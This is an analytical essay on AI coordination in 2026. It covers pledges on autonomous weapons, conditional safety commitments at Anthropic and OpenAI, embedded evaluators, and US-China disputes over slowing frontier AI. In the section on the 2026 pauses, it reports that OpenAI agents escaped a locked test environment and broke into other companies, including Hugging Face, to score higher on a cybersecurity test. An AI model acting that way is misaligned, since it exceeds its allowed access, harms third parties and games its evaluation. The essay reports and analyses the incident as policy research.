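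The A Coruña summit offers indirect evidence that governments take such promises seriously. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's 20 non-binding principles. The principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, but asked states to share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China declined. The United States had endorsed a vaguer blueprint at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

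A government would lose nothing by signing principles that had no effect. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, which suggests that they expected to have to follow them or at least to answer for ignoring them. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, so fear of being bound may not have been the main reason some governments refused to sign.

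A pledge is likely to affect doctrine most where journalists, courts and legislators can hold a military to its word. The Soviet Union's germ weapons program shows that a promise may do little in a closed state whose leaders want to break it. An unverified pledge on autonomous weapons could therefore restrain the United States more than China or Russia, and an American general could reasonably object to it for that reason. The objection is much weaker for nuclear launch, because an American president would want the same rule even if no other country kept it.

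War would test the pledge in any country. Liao warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is still involved, but hardly has time to judge any of them. Training and equipment that give the officer enough time and information would do more than a promise that a human will be involved, but they could also slow the military down.

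### A treaty without the strongest armies

Some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to negotiate outside the CCW, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments did this to ban cluster munitions in 2008, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that a treaty can take as little as fifteen months. Russia says moving the talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. A separate treaty would let a hundred or more states restrain themselves first, without the consent of Russia or the United States. It could, as campaigners hope, discourage manufacturers and make the weapons less respectable.

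It would also carry very different risks for different members. Ireland could give up autonomous weapons at little risk, but a country next to Russia would be giving up weapons that its most likely enemy keeps. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025 for this reason.

The 1925 treaty banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war suggests a compromise. Many governments that joined it reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used the weapons first. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would let Lithuania join a ban without promising to fight Russia at a disadvantage. But Lithuania and everyone else would have to keep the software ready, so the treaty would ban only the use of autonomous weapons, much like the ban China said it would support in 2018.

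## AI companies: promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic had promised not to train or release AI models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise and made some of its restraint depend on what competitors did. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training after security incidents involving their own models, without waiting for others to pause.

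### What each clause requires

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, and it doesn't require the leader to slow down.

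OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was safety-conscious and how close it was. An outsider would notice if OpenAI began helping a rival, but couldn't tell whether it should have started already. It is also unclear whether the promise still applies. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer include it, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June with the promise in it. *Our principles* commits OpenAI to being transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change.

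OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards the company requires for models whose dangerous capabilities it rates High or Critical. If a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival did and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

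This clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because of the public acknowledgement. But the advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, so a careless rival could influence a decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

OpenAI must stay more careful than the rival, so two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But both could still lower their level of care to just above that of the least careful company in the industry. Each could also truthfully claim that its own change added little risk, even if five such changes together added a lot. OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may be changed or removed.

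Google DeepMind has been vaguer. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. The sentence doesn't specify which organizations or how similar the measures must be, so an outsider could not tell whether the condition had been met.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally tied restraint to the capabilities of Anthropic's own models. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that became harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this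 out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two promises to delay that depend on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to build one. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then do at least as much as they do to reduce risk, and delay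 if necessary.

Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind and one of them is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether that is so. This is probably the most dangerous case, and the one a leading company is most likely to face. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, but it doesn't commit to it. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in. Much of the evidence it needs concerns models that its competitors haven't released, and outsiders have even less of it.

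### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge

Anthropic's main argument, which concerns risk from the whole industry, is that if one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

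Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. That gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research organization, described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would undermine the policy's purpose.

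Another justification, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any pledge has this problem if its maker also decides whether the threshold has been crossed. But letting someone else decide would address the problem at least as well as weakening the pledge did.

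The argument about pace has a different weakness. It depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every AI company can believe that about itself, and if they all do, they all have a reason to continue developing AI.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by an insider who had pushed for the change, argues that the old policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post also concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that if the promise had been conditional all along, the policy could have said so directly. The critic is right that this is a large change, because stating a condition tells others what would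 release a company from its promise, and merely reserving the right to amend the promise does not. Anthropic partly meets Hobbes's test for breaking an agreement, which is that some new fact must have arisen. It knew in 2023 that it had competitors, but it could not have known how ambiguous its tests would prove.

The new promises may also fail if every company copies them. Suppose two companies adopt Anthropic's clauses, and neither has a lead or strong evidence that the other can contain the risk. Neither would have to delay, so both could build a dangerous model without breaking their promises. Under the old pledge, both would have had to stop until their safeguards were adequate.

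This deadlock is easier to escape than one in which each company waits for the other to stop. Anthropic's second promise requires evidence that competitors can contain the risk, and each competitor can provide that evidence about itself without stopping work. If every leading company let outsiders examine its models and publish their findings, the promise could begin to bind Anthropic.

### Outside evaluators and the 2026 pauses

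In September 2026, Amodei wrote in his essay on slowing AI that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started receiving employee-like access. The team has six researchers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic cannot block METR's publications and can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of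 model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors, which include METR, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which six companies had pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators. It did not mention Altman's promise.

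So Anthropic moved first, and OpenAI's response was slower and weaker. The exchange resembles the small conciliatory steps that Osgood recommended to Cold War governments, and like those steps it risked little. Letting evaluators in doesn't stop a company from training models, and Anthropic would hardly be worse off if OpenAI had let nobody in. OpenAI's response is therefore poor evidence that a company would match a long and expensive pause. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said that until companies settle and publish the terms, such auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". METR's presence at both companies might still help each learn, within the limits of confidentiality, whether the other can contain the risk.

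The companies gave up more by pausing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that act on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

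OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

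In its 18 November progress report, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and has rebuilt its research systems to remove that access. It has also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

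These pauses show that a leading company can slow down alone for a short time without serious harm to its business. It may even save money, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. But each company paused to fix its own faults and could resume once it was satisfied with the repairs. A pause until researchers solved a hard safety problem could last years, and nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that a company would accept that while its competitors carried on.

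### Pledges that bind only when enough others sign

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urges the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios, the signatories say no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

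The petition is a request to the government, so signing it doesn't oblige anyone to stop work. Researchers could go further by each pledging to stop work on frontier training once, say, half of the researchers at every leading company had made the same pledge. The threshold would have to apply to each company separately, because if it were a total for the industry and most signatures came from Anthropic, the pledge would mainly stop Anthropic. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until enough people had signed, so that nobody risked their job for a pledge that never took effect. But the pledge would have less force as AI did more of the work. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, and a company in that position might manage with the researchers who hadn't signed.

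Companies could make the same kind of pledge to each other. As an invented example, suppose three equally strong companies each earn 10 units if they all race or all slow down. If only some slow down, each of those loses 4 units of business, which the racing companies share. Each racing company also creates a risk of disaster that costs each of the three companies, itself included, 3 units on average.

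| Companies that slow down | Each slowing company gets | Each racing company gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| One | 0 | 6 |
| Two | 3 | 15 |
| All three | 10 | – |

Without a pledge, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. It gets 1 instead of 0 if both others race, 6 instead of 3 if one of them slows down, and 15 instead of 10 if both do. All three therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 10 if they all slowed down.

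If a pledge binds only when all three companies have signed, a company that signs still gets 1 if another refuses, and gets 10 if the others sign. A company gains nothing by refusing to sign, because the others then won't slow down and let it get ahead.

If the pledge binds once two companies have signed, the two signers get 3 each, which is better than 1, but the third company gets 15. Each would like to be the third, so all of them may wait for the others to sign. The lower threshold still has an advantage if one company will never sign. A company that sees no danger in racing has no reason to join, and under the unanimous version it could block the other two, as any government can in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

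Real companies differ in strength. The leader keeps its lead if everyone slows down by the same amount, so it has more reason to sign than the example suggests. A follower may prefer to stay out and catch up while the others slow down.

The threshold also does nothing about cheating after the pledge takes effect. A company that secretly resumed racing would get 15 instead of 10. If the others found out, either of them could raise its payoff from 3 to 6 by resuming too. If both did, all three companies would be back at 1.

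Slowing down in small steps would limit what a company could lose before it noticed that competitors weren't slowing down too. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum gap between a company's frontier releases. The gap might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release until it reached a ceiling of 12 or 24 weeks. Release dates are public, so everyone could see if a company broke the schedule, and its competitors could then shorten their own gaps. The proposal estimates that companies now release every four to six weeks, so the first gaps wouldn't slow them down. A company that released every four weeks would first be delayed when the gap reached six.

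A more serious weakness is that the schedule limits releases but not training. Unreleased models can still do harm, as one from OpenAI did when it broke into Hugging Face. A company could keep training during every gap between releases and use the results internally, while its competitors would see only that it had released nothing. Evaluators embedded in the company could check whether it had also slowed its training.

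### Antitrust law and the government's part

An agreement between competitors to slow down might also be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a promise to release products later can look like a cartel's limit on output. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price bidding among its members would lead to cheap work that endangered the public. Courts are usually more lenient toward shared safety standards, so companies would take less legal risk by agreeing on tests than on a delay.

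Amodei wants the government to waive antitrust restrictions for frontier companies. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before addressing safety. He is right about steps a company takes on its own, such as admitting evaluators or pausing its own training. But a threshold pledge is an explicit agreement between rivals, and companies would be unwise to sign one without legal protection.

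Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind such a waiver. Cohere is a smaller competitor, so he has a commercial interest in this, but the concern is fair because the leading companies could profit from limits that kept others from catching up. A government could reduce this risk by approving each limit itself and giving smaller companies a chance to object.

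The government could also pass a law that binds all domestic companies at once, including any that would not agree to slow down. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation. In the three-company example, a fine of more than 5 units for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company, whatever the others did.

The laws passed so far are much weaker. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A company could comply by publishing a framework that allows it to continue whenever its competitors do. A stronger law would hold every company to the same standard and have an outside party judge compliance. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether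 those arguments are adequate. OpenAI has called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

An American law could give Anthropic the evidence it needs about OpenAI and Google, but not about companies in China. The condition on Anthropic's second promise to delay applies to all competitors with a highly capable model, wherever they are, so one careless Chinese company could keep the promise from taking effect.

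## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI and China's answer

In his September essay, Amodei asked American AI companies to slow down and the American government to make it harder for China to catch up in the meantime. These requests are hard to reconcile. Washington rejected the slowdown, Beijing objected to being held back, and each cited the other's conduct as a reason.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two recent developments changed his mind about speed. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to control the results. The other is the July break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved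 equally badly could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of such lessons. He believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers an extra year or two and they spent it on making AI systems behave as intended. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want companies to stop training models.

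Amodei's plan has three steps, though he says they need not happen strictly in order. First, each company lets embedded evaluators in, as Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) describes the aim of these agreements as keeping companies in China and elsewhere from accelerating while their American rivals hold back.

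So the American slowdown would not have to wait for China to agree. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) lists the means: restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorized distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. If these measures can hold China back, the United States needs less Chinese cooperation to slow down.

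Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by ambition, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. The least ambitious is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The second most ambitious is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The most ambitious is a full pause, which he thinks is unlikely.

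The ban on AI-assisted germ weapons would require little trust. Neither government wants its companies' models to help terrorists, so each gains by blocking such help even if the other doesn't. A speed limit is harder, because a country that secretly broke it could pull ahead. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where an AI is answering users' questions. Even a limit on something countable can miss what matters. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both countries then put more warheads on each missile. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on the inputs to AI research.

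In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei restated his aim toward China as to coordinate on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

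In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. This is the right question for anyone who cites a rival as the reason to continue. A pause that reliably included China would remove Amodei's objection about China, but he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and those reasons would remain.

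### The American refusal

Two days after the September essay appeared, Trump called Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the most sought-after AI chips. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, he told Huang that the United States must beat China and that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax". He added that the critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to succeed, which "could also be China."

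Other officials were less dismissive of the danger but also cited competition with China as a reason to continue. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the US House Speaker, said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

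Johnson argued against something Amodei had not proposed. If only Americans observed a long moratorium, they could well lose their lead, but a delay of a few weeks is much less risky if China is six or seven months behind, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates. Johnson's objection would be stronger if he had said how long the US could delay without losing its lead.

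A reliable Chinese promise to slow down would address Trump's worry about being overtaken, but not his view that the danger is a hoax. Bessent accepts that the companies could do harm, so he would have reason to consider an offer from Beijing.

### Three arguments from China

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He did not say what China would do if the United States slowed down. State newspapers and Chinese experts objected in more detail, making three arguments that would each need a different American reply.

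One argument is that a slowdown would protect the American lead. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that the state-owned China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Musk to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert interviewed by Qi, said that countries in the lead want everyone to slow down when they find it harder to stay ahead. He doubted that the companies would slow down themselves: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

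Ma's prediction has not held up well. At the end of November, Amodei and Altman said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had seriously hurt OpenAI's ability to compete, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. These are the companies' own accounts, but their pauses in the summer are also evidence against the prediction.

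Ma's argument about the gap is stronger, though whether a slowdown would preserve the gap depends on the kind of limit. A joint halt would preserve it, but a ceiling somewhat above today's best models would let China catch up. A speed limit on AI that builds AI might for a time restrain only the country with models good enough to do that work, probably the United States. Ma's objection is therefore weak against some kinds of slowdown but strong against Amodei's plan as a whole, because Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible and the chip controls could widen it.

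Chinese writers also suspect a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it published a warning about recursive self-improvement in June. A commercial motive explains the part of Amodei's plan about chips better than the part about slowing down, which is unlikely to impress investors. Chinese companies give away models that perform close to the American ones and cost much less to run, and Anthropic would profit from rules that made such models harder to build. Amodei may still be right about chips, but his company's financial interest is a good reason to want other people's judgment too.

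Another Chinese complaint is about who writes the rules. China Daily compared the three executives' plan to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". This is unfair to the part of the plan that concerns only democracies, since American companies don't need Beijing's permission to restrain themselves, but it is fair once they ask China to accept standards they have already settled. States without nuclear weapons at least took part in negotiating the treaty that bound them. Washington could meet this complaint without giving up much by drafting any speed limit with Chinese officials from the start.

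The remaining argument is that development comes first. Chinese experts made it most plainly at a forum in Hong Kong, which *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) dates to 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount," according to the Free Press Journal, which relayed the South China Morning Post's report. He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

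Gao puts development first, so no American concession would persuade him to support a slowdown, even if Washington offered China chips and a role in drafting the agreement. But he is an adviser and was not announcing government policy. The foreign ministry has never said whether China would accept a slowdown on equal terms.

### China's own warning

On the day China Daily dismissed Amodei's proposal, the Chinese government published an updated AI safety framework that includes one of his main worries. An official standards body drafted it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times, the drafters wrote that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", and that whether its speed and direction might exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance". Mint reports that they also warned of cyberattacks becoming more sophisticated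 and easier to carry out on a large scale.

Chinese officials therefore can't easily say that Americans invented the danger. But the document calls for vigilance, which a government can exercise without slowing AI development. It is better evidence that Beijing would discuss recursive self-improvement than that Beijing would limit it.

Gao said restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's speed limit addresses a similar danger, but it would restrict how fast AI improves itself rather than particular kinds of system. Gao's version would constrain developers less, since most AI work could continue unchanged. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that developers might not be able to tell beforehand that a frontier model was about to exceed its limits. If he is right, regulators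 who wait to identify a dangerous system may act too late, which strengthens the case for slowing the whole process.

### Each side cites the other

The two governments mostly objected to different halves of the same essay. Trump rejected the slowdown and suggested that it would help China. China's state newspapers attacked the chip controls and presented the slowdown as cover for them. The essay is unlikely to help both countries' enemies at once. It is more likely that each government objected to the half that would burden its own country.

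American officials say they can't slow down because China is racing. Chinese commentators say China can't trust an American call for restraint because the United States is holding China back. Each side has evidence for its view, since China is racing and the United States is restricting China's access to chips. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, said Americans always assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Chinese commentators make much the same assumption when they read a safety proposal as a plan for containment.

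In their deadlock over nuclear arsenals, Washington and Beijing have each said what they want the other to do, but neither has done so for AI. Trump hasn't offered to slow down if China does, and Xi hasn't named a level of access to chips at which China would accept a limit. Amodei came closest to stating a condition when he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, but he can't make an offer on behalf of the United States.

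### Chip controls: restraint imposed on the follower

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These controls are an unusual kind of restraint because China never agreed to them. States without nuclear weapons accepted their lower status by treaty, and Japan signed the naval treaty that gave it a smaller fleet. China has received nothing in exchange for having fewer chips. It owes the United States nothing in return for the controls, and the United States can't count China's slower progress as a Chinese contribution to safety.

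The case for export controls is mainly precautionary, since a larger lead gives the leader more time for testing and repairs before rivals catch up. The controls also don't require China's agreement or inspectors in Chinese data centers. IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends stronger controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with action against distillation, to give the United States "more time and leverage" over the risks of automated AI research. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress.

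This argument works only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. The controls lengthen the lead whatever American companies do with it, and Trump wants to use it to win. Without a law or an agreement that slows the companies down, the controls would set China back without producing the caution that was supposed to justify them. Amodei's plan addresses this with domestic limits, but the government has so far favored the controls much more than the limits.

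The main argument against the controls is that they make any American offer harder to believe. A Chinese official who hears Washington propose joint restraint while tightening the supply of chips may conclude that the aim is to keep China behind permanently. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that expects a rival to use such an advantage against it has a strong reason to race harder before the gap becomes too large. Bauschard also asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

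In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that the controls may be sound but thinks it unwise to lead with them when proposing a partnership. He doubts that China will negotiate after being called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", and would rather begin with what both countries stand to lose. Amodei could use politer language without giving anything up, but I doubt that wording is the main obstacle, since Chinese companies would still be short of chips.

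The New Indian Express bases its criticism on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The newspaper interprets Amodei's essay as an attempt to prevent this by cutting off chips. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the follower comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe.

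A simpler example, with invented numbers, suggests that chip controls can also help, depending on whether the follower can get them lifted by cooperating. Suppose the leader has paused. The follower values staying behind at 4 if it can buy chips freely and at 3 if it can't. It values overtaking the leader at 10 and a disaster at −20. If it races on, it runs a 5% risk of disaster. If it avoids disaster, its chance of overtaking the leader is 50% if it can buy chips freely and 30% if it can't.

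| Leader's policy on chips | Value to the follower of racing on | Value to the follower of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 5.65 | 4 |
| Controls that stay whatever the follower does | 3.85 | 3 |
| Controls that end if the follower pauses | 3.85 | 4 |

If the follower thinks the risk of disaster is 5%, it races on when there are no controls. It also races on when the controls are permanent, because they make both racing and pausing less attractive. It pauses only when pausing would end the controls. If it thought the risk was 12%, it would pause in all three cases. This supports the article's view that Amodei should have given more than one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

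Amodei's promise to keep export controls in place while seeking coordination puts China in the middle row. He has a reason to keep them, because China would be better placed to break out of a pause if it could buy chips freely while the pause lasted. Washington could reduce that risk by lifting the controls in stages, or by letting Chinese companies rent computing power in data centers abroad while keeping the ability to cut off their access. IFP also wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data center and fund research on verification, which would make such a trade easier to check.

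The chip export controls are negotiable. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds. He could instead have asked China to restrain its AI development in return for the chips.

### Countries without frontier laboratories

Most countries have no company that could build a frontier model, so neither Amodei nor Trump is asking them to hold back. A race or a slowdown would still affect these countries. Kumari asks whether they can have any say if two powers set the pace, and points out that American and Chinese decisions could also shape how the rest of the world governs AI.

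Their governments have mostly asked for access to the technology, a share of its benefits and a vote on its rules. India has put access first. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which he co-chaired, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. A slowdown could work against that priority by delaying cheaper medicine or better schooling for people who have had little from AI so far. But it could also lower the risk of a large cyberattack or an engineered disease, which a poor country would find harder to recover from.

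A vote on how AI is governed is harder to get. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. China has presented itself as the answer to this exclusion. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. It was founded in Shanghai a year later. Xi has also urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI, according to The Free Press Journal.

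China has an interest in this, since many of these countries would probably side with it against American chip controls. But it can also offer them AI models. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that describes recent Chinese models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as close to the frontier, free to download and much cheaper to run. A slowdown that ended the release of such models would hurt governments that rely on them, so they would probably want a promise of continued access before supporting one.

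The claim to a vote seems to me the strongest of the three on fairness, because a disaster caused by an American or Chinese model could kill people whose governments had no part in building it. That doesn't mean every country should have a veto. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show how easily one government can use a veto to stop the rest. A right to see incident reports and to object before the two powers settle a limit would give other countries some protection without letting any one of them block the limit.

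A few countries without frontier laboratories already have more power than a vote would give them. The Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment needed to produce advanced chips, so American controls on that equipment depend on their cooperation. In return, they could ask that American companies use the extra time for safety.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Trump met Xi in Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of superintelligence, which was to meet again by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

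Bessent described the aims more fully in November. He said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions.

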